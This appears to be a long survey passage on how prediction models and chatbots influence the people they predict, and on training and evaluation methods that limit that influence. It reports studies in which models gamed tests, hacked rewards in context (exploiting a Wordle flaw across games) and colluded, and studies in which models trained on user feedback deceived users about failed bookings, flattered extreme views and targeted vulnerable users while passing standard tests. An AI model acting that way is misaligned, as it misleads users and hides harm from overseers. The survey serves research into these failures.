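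In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The table shows the four situations they tested.

| Situation | What the model learned to do | How it gained approval |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful | Encourage drug use, violence or theft | Pleased the judge |
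| A user asks a political question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views | Pleased the judge |
| A booking fails without the user seeing it | Claim that it succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip | Deceived or diverted the judge |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the dangers, so that the user tries it | Changed the judge |

Only the last situation clearly involves changing the judge. The simulated user enjoys the harmful activity and then rates the rest of the conversation more highly, so training rewards the model for getting the user to try it. Williams and colleagues call this situation unrealistic. In exploratory tests, they also trained on conversations of up to ten steps, which would give a model more time to influence the user. Training became unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with conversations of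 one or two steps.

There is better evidence that models learn to please judges in harmful ways. In one study, a model that had been through safety training rarely behaved badly at first, except in one situation, yet it learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, did the same. When only 2% of the users in another situation rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were the same as before training.

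As a remedy, mixing in safety data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model often helped more. In the booking task, filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the trained model learned to talk users out of their trips instead, which is harder to detect.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two other small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The share of one model's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, which they report as a 188.6% increase. The other model's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, but the share of its product descriptions that were misleading rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. People preferred this second model's product descriptions to those of its untrained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the persuasive gains carried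 over to real readers. But each simulated audience member had a fixed personality, so the models could please the audience but could not lastingly change it.

Companies do select models by how real users respond. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's stated goal was to get more people to use the chatbot and to get them to use it more. It tested each new version by comparing randomly chosen groups of users over seven days. Seven of the eight versions it released after launch raised engagement, with active users engaging up to 19.4% more.

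One version shows that optimizing for a stand-in for users can fail to please the users. Meta's reward model scored this version's replies higher than its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations. But its win rate on the company's internal conversations was 43.7%, and engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

Here the selection uses results from after deployment, so Hudson's second route is possible. If a version made people more dependent on the chatbot within a week, their extra use would count as an improvement in the test. Nie and colleagues don't report whether any version changed users in this way, and better conversation would also raise engagement. Shi and colleagues' 28-day study found a shift towards AI, which suggests that a longer test could reward more of this effect than a seven-day one.

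### Feedback within one deployment

The navigation app that showed the last measured travel time kept changing its advice without any retraining. Language models can enter similar loops when their earlier outputs, or the results of those outputs, become their input. *In-context reward hacking* is reward hacking that happens through such a loop, while the model's weights stay the same.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one copy of a language model revise 23 college application essays while another copy graded them and suggested improvements. After five rounds with GPT-3.5, the model's grades had risen well above those of human graders, who thought the essays got worse at the end. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller and the human grades rose too.

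The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 to grade each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, and its grades stayed close to the human ones. With the same instructions, it had graded the same essays more generously after a shared conversation, so in that sense the loop changed the grading as well as the essays. When the writer and the grader saw different numbers of earlier rounds, the gap between the model's grades and the human ones was no longer statistically significant.

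The feedback loop can also pass through an audience. Pan and colleagues describe a separate experiment in which a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to get more engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. The developer never trained the model to be toxic, but the feedback favoured more engaging tweets, and those were also more toxic.

Newer models still exploit faulty feedback. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, treats this as a problem distinct from reward hacking during training. *COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect test results while they wrote code. Even the latest models at the time often followed those results and moved away from correct solutions.

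*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of earlier games, in an environment with a flaw that let them access the hidden word. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often needed several games to discover the flaw, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 never used it. This shows that memory can preserve a bad strategy without any training. The models were cheating on a fixed target, though, because nothing they did changed the hidden word.

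### Do accurate predictors seek influence?

Sharadin, in *Predicting and Preferring*, argues that training a model for accuracy rewards it equally whether it changes its predictions to fit the world or changes the world to fit its predictions. The paper is about a proposed medical model that would predict which treatment incapacitated patients would choose. If telling people what they prefer makes them more likely to prefer it, the model could become more accurate by shaping their wishes. Sharadin concludes that researchers should not test such models on patients until they can show that the models have no incentive to do this.

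Sharadin is right that an accuracy score doesn't record why a prediction came true, so a hospital that judged the model only by its accuracy would have no reason to prefer that it predict patients' answers without influencing them. But it doesn't follow that training has made the model indifferent between the two. If the model learned from a survey that patients filled in years ago, no prediction could have changed their answers, and training rewarded only predictions that fit them. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, Sharadin shows that an incentive to influence the answers may be present after deployment, but not that training reveals it.

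The reply from consequence-blindness also has limits. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* concedes that its argument partly breaks down when training data include model outputs, because a model can then affect what it later learns from. This doesn't automatically create an incentive to steer. The bank's records also depended on its earlier models, yet the incentive to overstate stayed hidden. A model can also produce manipulative text because it has learned to imitate manipulative people, even if manipulation never made its predictions more accurate.

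How a hospital uses the results therefore matters more than whether it calls the goal "accuracy". Suppose it tries several versions of the medical model, asks patients after they recover whether they agree with their treatment, and keeps the version with the most agreement. Patients may come to approve of whatever treatment they received, especially if the hospital tells them that a model predicted they would want it. The hospital could then keep a version that was good at producing this approval but no better at predicting what patients wanted before treatment.

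*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises the same concern about much more capable systems. An AI that maximized the accuracy of its predictions over the long term might gain by making the world more predictable. The paper proposes training a predictor without such a long-term goal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* likewise requires that the effects of a prediction never feed back into training, but considers whether a goal-directed process could still emerge inside the model.

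The possibility that a model has learned to move the target is the hardest to rule out by testing. A model that reports probabilities and a model that chooses whichever report will score best can give identical answers on every historical record, because none of those outcomes depended on either model's output. The difference appears only when people act on the predictions or a tester simulates them doing so.

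## Training methods that limit or use the influence

Developers can't tell from past records whether a model would exploit its influence, but they can choose a training method that doesn't reward it for doing so. Regularization and fresh data help retraining converge, but they don't determine which answer the model should be trained to give. The methods below differ mainly in which answer they train the model to give.

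### The answer if nobody had read it

In AI safety, an *oracle* is a system that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worried that a capable oracle might pick its answers for their effect on readers, and proposed scoring it only on answers that nobody reads. On a small, random share of occasions, which they call *erasures*, a mechanism hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. On all other occasions the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer. The reward is

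R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the outcome, o is the answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. This *counterfactual oracle* does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads the answer. An unread answer can't change the outcome, so there is nothing to gain from manipulation.

In an experiment, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. For this company, only a prediction of 10.5 would have come true after people read it. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions, but not on those that people read.

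The method needs enough unread answers to learn from. Suppose a hospital wants to estimate, to within 5 percentage points, how often a certain type of patient is readmitted when staff don't see a risk score. If the readmission rate is near 50%, this takes about 385 unread scores for 95% confidence. To collect them, the hospital must score about 38,500 such patients at an erasure rate of 1%, or about 3,850 at 10%. A higher erasure rate shortens the wait, but about 385 patients still go without a score that might have brought them extra care. Estimating the readmission rate to within 1 point takes about 9,600 unread scores.

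*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) avoids this drawback with a variant that erases answers only in the system's planning model, so people can read every real answer. However, the planning model must then accurately predict what people would do without the answer.

Either way, the oracle predicts what would happen if no one read its answer, which is not what most users want to know. If drivers leaving the concert would not think of the small road without the app, the oracle predicts a 10-minute drive, but displaying that prediction leads to a 40-minute drive. For warnings, this kind of prediction is often the useful one. A doctor deciding whether to give extra care wants to know what will happen without that care, and *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions, which they can use to prevent the predicted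 harm.

The design fails if someone can manipulate the automatic scorer, or if the operators respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle would then do best by predicting what happens after people read the second one's answer. A chatbot has this problem on a large scale, because hiding one answer doesn't hide the similar answers it gives other people or undo the effect of answers people have already read.

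Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that people consider safe. This limits what an answer can do, but people still read it, so a prediction that a share price will rise could make the price rise. If two such oracles each supply half of a longer message, two safe halves could also form a dangerous message, unless the operators check and score the first half before asking for the second.

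### Blocking a path of influence

Some developers train a model on simulated reactions, so the training program could work out how a different forecast would change what people do. A *stop-gradient* is an instruction to treat the reaction as fixed when calculating the slope of the loss. For the bank, the full slope was

2(θ − *a*) − 2βθ

and a stop-gradient deletes the second term. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe an algorithm called PerfGD that keeps both terms in order to find the performative optimum. Without the second, training can find only the stable point.

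A stop-gradient is easy to apply because the developer only needs to know where the reaction enters the program, not the value of β. But it affects only the gradient, so the incentive returns if the company later chooses among versions by their results after release. A stop-gradient also doesn't help the developer choose among several forecasts that would each come true, as in the bank-run example.

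A model trained with a stop-gradient still influences outcomes, even though the training gives it no incentive to. Compared with predicting 50% for everyone, the bank's stable model raises repayment among applicants with good records by 3.3 percentage points. The optimal model raises it by 5 points, so the stable model has two thirds of the optimal model's effect.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a more selective block for systems that plan over several steps. The developer first marks part of the world as *delicate* if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to harm it on purpose. The paper's main example is a user's preferences. A *path-specific objective* then scores each action as if the delicate part had developed along some baseline, regardless of how the action actually affects it.

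Suppose a video platform is choosing a series for a viewer. A crime series would get 5 minutes of viewing today and 8 tomorrow, because it changes her taste. A gardening series would get 6 minutes each day and leave her taste unchanged. If the platform compares total viewing, it chooses the crime series, which gets 13 minutes to the gardening series' 12. If it calculates tomorrow's viewing with today's taste, the crime series gets only 10 minutes, so it chooses the gardening series.

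A system trained this way can still respond to changes it didn't cause. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' tests, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. The path-specific score assumes that the person is still there, so pushing earns nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

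Farquhar and colleagues suggest three baselines. The developer can simulate how preferences would develop under a trusted alternative, such as random recommendations. More crudely, the developer can use a rule for how preferences usually drift or, most crudely, assume that they don't change. Over more than one step, experiments alone can't measure the effects needed to compute the objective, so the developer has to rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

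Now suppose the crime series would get 7 minutes today. The path-specific score is then 14 to 12 in its favour, so the platform shows it, and the viewer's taste changes anyway. The objective neither rewards nor penalises that change.

Farquhar and colleagues found the same thing in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. All three baselines slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Context swapping reduced drift at first and increased it later. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since many things already influence them, but they know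 of no way to prove stability in general.

A training penalty can reduce a model's influence on users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses records of how people behaved under past recommenders to train a model of how preferences change. With this model, a developer can estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it. The developer compares the estimate with a baseline, such as users' initial preferences or the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations, and penalizes unwanted shifts during training. In the paper's tests, penalized recommenders produced shifts significantly closer to those it had defined as safe.

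The penalty has to be large enough to change what the platform shows. In the first version of the viewer example, the crime series leads by 1 minute and changes tomorrow's viewing by 3 minutes, so the platform still shows it unless the penalty exceeds a third of a minute per minute of change. The method also depends on the preference model. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues point out that nobody can observe preferences directly, so developers can check only whether the model predicts behaviour. Choosing the baseline also means deciding whether earlier or later preferences should count.

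### Forecasters who compete

In the intensive care unit, no single forecast came true, because patients died 90% of the time without extra care and 20% of the time with it. The hospital can instead ask for both numbers. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves when this works in general. The forecast must affect the outcome only through the action it is conditional on. If patients' families also respond to the forecasts, the two death rates could still change. Hudson adds that the actions must be detailed enough, because a forecast for each restaurant can still influence what a diner orders there.

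Even when the correct probabilities are fixed, a forecaster can lower its expected loss by misreporting one of them, because the hospital observes only the outcome of the action it takes. If both forecasts are accurate, the hospital gives extra care, and the forecaster's expected squared loss is 0.16. If the forecaster instead predicts that 95% of patients would die even with extra care, the hospital withholds it. The outcome then tests only the correct forecast that 90% would die without extra care, and the expected loss falls to 0.09. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't solve this problem in general.

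Hudson solves it with a *joint scoring rule* for two or more forecasters. Each one's score is

own accuracy score − average accuracy score of the others

so the scores add up to zero. In the simplest version of the method, the hospital takes the action with the most favourable forecast from anyone.

Suppose two forecasters both know the truth, and the first one lies about extra care. The second still says 20%, so the hospital gives the care and can test the lie. The liar's expected loss is 0.7225 and the honest forecaster's is 0.16, so the liar scores −0.5625 and the other +0.5625. If the hospital had believed the liar and withheld care, both forecasters would have been right about the 90%. Each would have had an expected loss of 0.09 and a score of 0, which is also the score each would get if both were honest. Making the outcome more predictable lowers both forecasters' losses equally, so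 it doesn't change either one's score.

Hudson proves that honest forecasts from everyone are an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can do better by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action it would prefer if it knew the truth, and the forecasts for that action are honest, though forecasts for other actions may be wrong. Hudson also proves that only zero-sum rules of this kind achieve this without encoding which outcomes are good. A search that repeatedly halves the list could find the best of 1,000 actions in about ten comparisons.

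Hudson tested the method on small neural networks, with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. The training deliberately let the networks learn from their effect on the decision. Without the joint score, they became more accurate about the chosen action, but their accuracy across all the actions improved early on and then got much worse. The decision-maker's results also stopped improving earlier, and at a lower level, than with the joint score. With the joint score, both kinds of accuracy improved.

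In a second experiment, Hudson tried to remove manipulation that networks had already learned. Scoring a network against an exact copy of itself worked about as well as a stop-gradient on the decision. Scoring two slightly different predictions from the same network worked faster and removed more manipulation than the stop-gradient did.

The proofs assume that all forecasters know the same true probabilities. Suppose 50% of patients die under treatment X and 52% under treatment Y. Both forecasters know the figure for X, but the second wrongly believes that 70% die under Y. If the first reports 49% for Y, the hospital chooses Y. The first forecaster is then wrong by 3 percentage points and the second by 18, which gives the first an expected score of 0.0315 instead of the 0 it would get by reporting honestly. It gains by steering the hospital towards a slightly worse treatment that its rival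 understands poorly. Hudson tested a mild form of this problem, in which the forecasters' predictions differed slightly, and found no harm, but left the theory for unequal knowledge to future work.

The rule can also fail if the forecasters collude. If both tell the same lie about extra care, the hospital withholds it and each scores 0, the same score they would get for honesty. The rule relies on one of them abandoning the lie to score 0.5625. Two forecasters whose only goal is a high score have a reason to do this, but two copies of a model that shared some other goal might not.

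There are also ways to correct the score of a single forecaster. Boeken and colleagues propose leaving out the part of the squared loss that comes from chance and scoring only an estimate of the penalty for a wrong probability. If *n* people receive the same forecast *f*, and a share *p̂* of them have the outcome, the estimate is

(*p̂* − *f*)² − *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/(*n* − 1)

The bank then has no reason to overstate the signal, because making repayment easier to predict no longer improves its score. This requires at least two outcomes under the same forecast. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all score equally well. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) finds another class of rules that discourage manipulation, in a model that includes audits.

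### The lowest loss after people react

A developer can also accept the influence and look for the performative optimum. In the method Kehrenberg and colleagues describe, the developer deploys a varied set of models, uses the results to estimate the distribution map, and finds the model with the lowest performative risk under that estimate. The bank could learn β from two deployments, at θ = 0 and θ = 0.1, and calculate that the optimum is θ = 0.2 without trying it.

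Small estimation errors can undo the benefit. Suppose that, by chance, 63.5% of applicants with good records repaid instead of 62.5%, so the second signal appears to be 0.135. The bank would estimate β at 0.35 and deploy θ = 0.333. Its actual loss would be 0.2389, compared with 0.2322 from ordinary retraining. To measure a repayment rate to within one percentage point, the bank needs about 9,000 loans. Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish this statistical error from *misspecification*, an error in the assumed form of the response that more data can't fix. They know of no dataset that records a real distribution map, so most experiments add a simulated response to existing data.

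*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) studies how minimizing performative risk affects people when outcomes are yes-or-no. In one example, a company announces how often its drug works, and the placebo effect moves the true cure rate towards the announced one. Suppose the drug would cure 60% of patients without any announcement. Under ordinary retraining, the company announces 60%, and 60% recover. The table shows what happens if the company minimizes performative risk instead. Feedback strength is the fraction of the gap between the original cure rate and the announced rate that the placebo effect closes.

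| Feedback strength | Announced cure rate | Actual cure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 65% | 61.25% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% |

More patients recover, but the company's exaggeration makes it harder for doctors to compare drugs. The objective also doesn't reward recoveries. If the drug would cure 40% of patients and the feedback strength is 0.5, the company minimizes the loss by announcing that the drug cures nobody, and the actual cure rate falls to 20%.

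Negative feedback changes the comparison between retraining and minimizing performative risk. Suppose road A has a 60% chance of being the quieter of two roads when drivers see no forecast, and the feedback strength is −0.25. Retraining lowers that chance to 55% in the first round, while minimizing performative risk lowers it only to 56.25%. Over time, however, the retrained forecast becomes accurate, while the forecast that minimizes performative risk remains biased.

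Counting losses from later rounds can bias a company's forecasts. When companies update forecasts faster than people respond to them, a company that counts only the next round's loss reports honestly, but one that counts two rounds misstates its first forecast to make the second outcome easier to predict. Tsoy and colleagues describe this as an incentive to manipulate the average outcome.

These results support the argument that performative risk minimization amounts to steering people. Minimizing performative risk means choosing a model for both its predictions and its effect on the population, with prediction loss as the measure of both. That loss is equally low whether nearly everyone recovers or hardly anyone does. Patients, who have not been asked whether they want to become more predictable, would care a great deal about the difference.

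Both retraining and minimizing performative risk change people, and with negative feedback retraining can change them more. Unlike retraining, minimizing performative risk involves searching for changes that make people easier to predict, and with strong feedback this search can lead to extreme predictions.

Developers can also put the same knowledge of how people respond to better use. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that under outcome performativity, a developer who has learned the response well enough can replace the prediction loss with another objective. For example, a school could choose the predictions that lead to the most graduations. The school would still be steering outcomes, but parents and students could see the goal and object to it.

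### The methods compared

| Method | Target | Information needed | Effect on the incentive | Effect on actual influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | The outcome if nobody reads the answer | Outcomes after unread answers | Removes it, if the scorer is secure | None on the answers people read |
| Stop-gradient | The outcome under the current reaction, treated as fixed | Where the reaction enters the training program | Removes it from gradient descent only | Leaves the influence of the stable model |
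| Path-specific objective | Success if preferences had followed a baseline | A simulation or rule for the baseline | Removes it for the protected preferences | Leaves side effects |
| Penalty on preference shifts | Success minus a charge for unwanted shifts | A model of how preferences change | Reduces it, depending on the penalty | Reduces it, if the model is right |
| Joint scoring rule | The outcome of each possible action | Two or more equally informed forecasters | Cancels it, unless they collude | Forecasts still guide the decision |
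| Performative risk minimization | The outcome that the model itself brings about | How people would react to models not yet deployed | Makes it part of the objective | Compared with retraining, usually more under positive feedback and less under negative |

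## Evaluating a model that changes its own test

A developer who removes a model's incentive to influence people still has to find out how much the model influences them, which the usual tests don't measure.

Before release, developers test a model on questions with known answers, but those answers were recorded before anyone used the model. For example, the 10-minute forecast for the small road was right only until drivers saw it. Testing on old data can also rank models in the wrong order, as it did with the bank's stable and optimal models.

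Outcomes collected after a model's release reflect the conditions in which it is used, but a high score on them doesn't show how much of the model's accuracy comes from predicting outcomes and how much from influencing them. A mortality model, for example, could score well partly because doctors stopped treating patients it predicted would die.

### Hiding some of the predictions

Suppose a gym's app predicts whether each member will come to a class they have booked, and shows them the prediction. The developer hides the prediction from a random half of the members but still records it. The predictions come true 80% of the time for members who see them and 65% of the time for the others.

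Because members were randomly chosen to see predictions, the two groups were otherwise alike. If members don't influence one another, the 15-point gap is the average effect of showing predictions on how often they come true. The 65% comes closer to measuring the model's foresight, but it also needs a baseline, because if 65% of members attend anyway, a model that always predicts attendance would do just as well.

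The gap is also a net figure. Showing the predictions to 100 members may have made 15 more predictions come true, or it may have made 30 come true and 15 others fail. The gap doesn't measure whether the members are better off.

The developer needs about 140 members in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap this large at the usual 5% significance level, and about 1,650 in each to measure the gap to within 3 points with 95% confidence.

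*Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, an essay about systems that infer people's mental states, recommends comparing three ways of handling an inference. For example, a system that infers someone is anxious could keep this hidden, tell the person but do nothing more, or use the inference to choose a treatment. The comparison would show whether a change in the person came from being told or from the treatment.

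Hiding predictions can deprive people of help. Fybish and Susnjak note that keeping some patients outside a model's influence raises serious ethical concerns in medicine. A hospital that can't introduce a model on every ward at once could at least choose the order at random and compare the wards that have it with those that don't have it yet.

### When people influence one another

Friends at a gym tend to go to the same classes. Suppose 60% of the predictions would have come true if nobody had seen them. Members who see a prediction of "will attend" come more often and bring friends whose own predictions were hidden, which raises agreement between predictions and attendance to 65% in the hidden group. If agreement is 80% among members who saw their predictions, the app raised it by 20 points in that group and by 5 in the hidden group, but the trial shows only the 15-point difference between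 them.

The problem is worse on the small road. If the app hides its forecast from one driver in ten, those of them who take the road sit in the same jam as everyone else. The forecast is equally wrong for both groups, so the gap between them is zero even though the app caused the jam.

The developer can avoid this problem by randomly assigning whole gyms to show predictions to all their members or to none. A third set of gyms that shows them to half the members would reveal how the effect grows with exposure. But members of the same gym tend to behave alike, so each extra member adds less information. With 100 members per gym and a correlation of 0.05 between their results, each group needs about 820 people, or nine gyms, instead of 140 people. This design still fails if the influence spreads between gyms, and for a popular chatbot there may be no comparable group of people it hasn't affected.

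### An accurate model that harms patients

Even a perfect measurement of a model's influence on its own accuracy wouldn't show whether the model does any good. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and continues treatment only for patients with a good prognosis, meaning those with slow-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients it helped most.

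Suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour. Under the old policy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive six months. Radiotherapy does nothing for the slow group, but without it only 20 of the fast group survive. The new policy therefore leads to 20 more deaths within six months.

The *AUC*, a common measure of a medical model's accuracy, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. Here it rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The patients who lost their treatment were the ones the model had already predicted would die, so their deaths make the model look more accurate.

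Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simple setting with one treatment and two types of patient. The hospital used to treat either everybody or nobody. It now treats only one type, and its mix of patients hasn't changed. The table shows what a change in AUC means in this setting.

| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
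| Patients at high risk | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good prognosis | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

If a hospital withdrew every model whose AUC fell, it would therefore withdraw some that were saving lives. The readmission model that triggers useful extra care is in the top row.

Calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, is more informative. The radiotherapy model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated only if using it changes no group's survival, either because treatment stays the same or because the new treatment works no better or worse. A useful model must therefore lose its calibration, so a hospital has to check whether survival is higher or lower than predicted. Retraining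 the model removes this evidence, because the new model correctly predicts 20%. Doctors then seem to have even more reason to withhold radiotherapy.

The result comes from proofs and simulations, without patient data. In some simulations, harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even when the treatment helped patients on average. Hospitals rarely treated everybody or nobody before they deployed a model, so the table may not apply to them directly. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives some randomly chosen care providers access to the model, then compares outcomes for all patients of the providers with and without access.

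### Comparing one prediction with another

Hiding a prediction isn't always possible. A bank, for example, has to put each applicant in some risk category. *Intervention testing* instead compares the effects of different predictions. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl test for outcome performativity by randomly assigning one of two predictions to each case, before anyone trains or deploys a model, and checking whether the outcomes differ.

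If the outcome occurs at rate *a*₀ after one prediction and *a*₁ after the other, they estimate that each group needs

N = 3.84 × [2(*a*₀ + *a*₁) − (*a*₀ + *a*₁)²] / [2(*a*₀ − *a*₁)²]

cases. For the borrower who defaults 10% of the time at the normal interest rate and 16% at the higher one, this gives 241 per group. That is too few for a dependable test. The formula sets the expected result exactly at the threshold for significance, so about half of such trials would miss the effect. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 490 per group.

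Effects quickly become impractical to detect as they get smaller. With default rates of 15% and 16%, the formula gives about 10,000 per group. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term *regions of indistinguishability* for cases that can't be resolved within a given budget. They suggest that deploying a model may be inappropriate where testing is too costly or unethical and no other detection method works.

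They also tried the test on records from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a detectable effect in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect in the men's section was tiny, and even with random samples of 100,000 records, the test detected it only 52% of the time. This is a useful check on the method, but a position on a page is not really a prediction about a customer.

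The test can miss effects that cancel out. If a high-risk label gets some students helpful tutoring but discourages others just as much, the overall graduation rates will be equal. The method also requires people to act on predictions that are often wrong. So does a method that Fybish and Susnjak describe for detecting a deployed model's influence in a data stream, which deliberately misclassifies some cases.

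### Learning from recorded predictions

A developer can sometimes estimate how much a model's predictions influence outcomes without running an experiment, by training a second model to predict the outcome from both a person's features and the first model's prediction. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, show when this works. It generally fails because the deployed model always makes the same prediction for people with the same features. If everyone with a poor credit record gets a high risk score, a developer can't tell from the data whether the record or the score led to any defaults.

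They identify three situations in which the two effects can be separated:

- **The predictions contain random noise.** People with the same features then get different predictions, as in an experiment.
- **The model is more complex than the direct effect of the features.** Suppose risk rises in a straight line with debt, but the model's predictions follow a curve. Any matching curve in the defaults must come from the predictions.
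- **The predictions fall into categories.** If the features affect the outcome smoothly, a jump at the boundary between two categories must come from the category. The Wisconsin study used this idea when it compared students on either side of a cutoff.

Without noise, the method depends on assumptions about the world that the developer can't fully check against the data. If risk rises nonlinearly with debt, the developer may wrongly attribute the curve to the model. The developer can use the categories to measure the model's effect only near the boundary, unless the features and the prediction contribute separately to the outcome.

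Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang tested the method on census income records with simulated responses to predictions, usually using 200,000 examples. Under each of the three conditions, the second model, when given the recorded prediction, could forecast outcomes under a new model about as well as if it had been trained on the new model's own data. When none of the conditions held, it forecast worse with the prediction than without it.

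A little noise was enough in these simulations, but a real effect may be much harder to detect. Suppose the bank randomly raises or lowers its predictions for applicants with good records by 5 percentage points. With a feedback strength of 0.25, the repayment rates of the two groups differ by 2.5 points, and the bank needs about 5,800 loans in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Like the simple gym trial, the method assumes that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else's outcome.

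None of this is possible unless the developer records what the model predicted for each person, and few public datasets include this.

### How far a search engine can move clicks

A company's performative power is the largest average change in people's outcomes that it could cause by switching from its current action to another on a specified list. The effect of any one action gives a lower bound, so nobody needs to test the whole list. *Performative Power* (2022) uses another team's estimates for search advertising to calculate that an advertisement gets 0.0048 more clicks per view in the top slot than in the second, a 21% increase over the second slot's average rate.

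Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this for ordinary search results without the search company's help. They built a browser extension that took about 40 milliseconds to randomly rearrange the results before the page appeared. Over five months, 85 people made 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all of them on Google. They discarded the data from each person's first four days in case people behaved differently at first. A repeated search always got the same treatment.

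Swapping the top two results reduced the original top result's share of clicks from 43% to 24%. Moving it to third place reduced its share by 27 percentage points. Advertisements and shopping boxes strengthened the effect. On searches that normally show a shopping box, the top result lost 66% of its clicks when it moved down one place and boxes and advertisements appeared above it.

Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average, so judging a search engine's ranking by clicks would support any of the orders tested. The clicks still contained some information about quality, since Google's own first choice got more clicks in first place than the other results did there. But only the random swaps make it possible to separate the effect of position from the effect of quality.

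To show what the numbers could mean for a competition case, the researchers imagine a price-comparison site that gets 80% of its referrals from Google. Of those referrals, 70% come while the site is among the top two results. If Google can divert about 53% of these top-two clicks, it controls 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's referrals.

The participants were people the researchers knew or contacted, so the exact percentages may not hold for other users. The calculation also assumes that people don't affect one another's clicks, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner consider reasonable for searches over a short period. That assumption would be less reasonable for chatbot answers that people discuss and copy.

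A similar extension could reorder the products that a chatbot recommends. However, performative power measures what one company could change by acting differently, so it can miss influence that companies share. For example, when five models invent the same package name, fixing one model protects only that model's users.

### When the graders have used the model

A language model's score on open-ended tasks depends on human raters, reference answers or another model acting as a judge, and earlier models may have influenced all three. Raters may have come to like a chatbot's style. Writers may have drafted the reference answers with a chatbot. An automated judge may have learned from both, so its agreement with the raters isn't independent evidence that either is right.

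The experiments from 2025 and 2026 on judging faces and on daily conversations with ChatGPT make it plausible that exposure to models changes test scores, but neither measured by how much.

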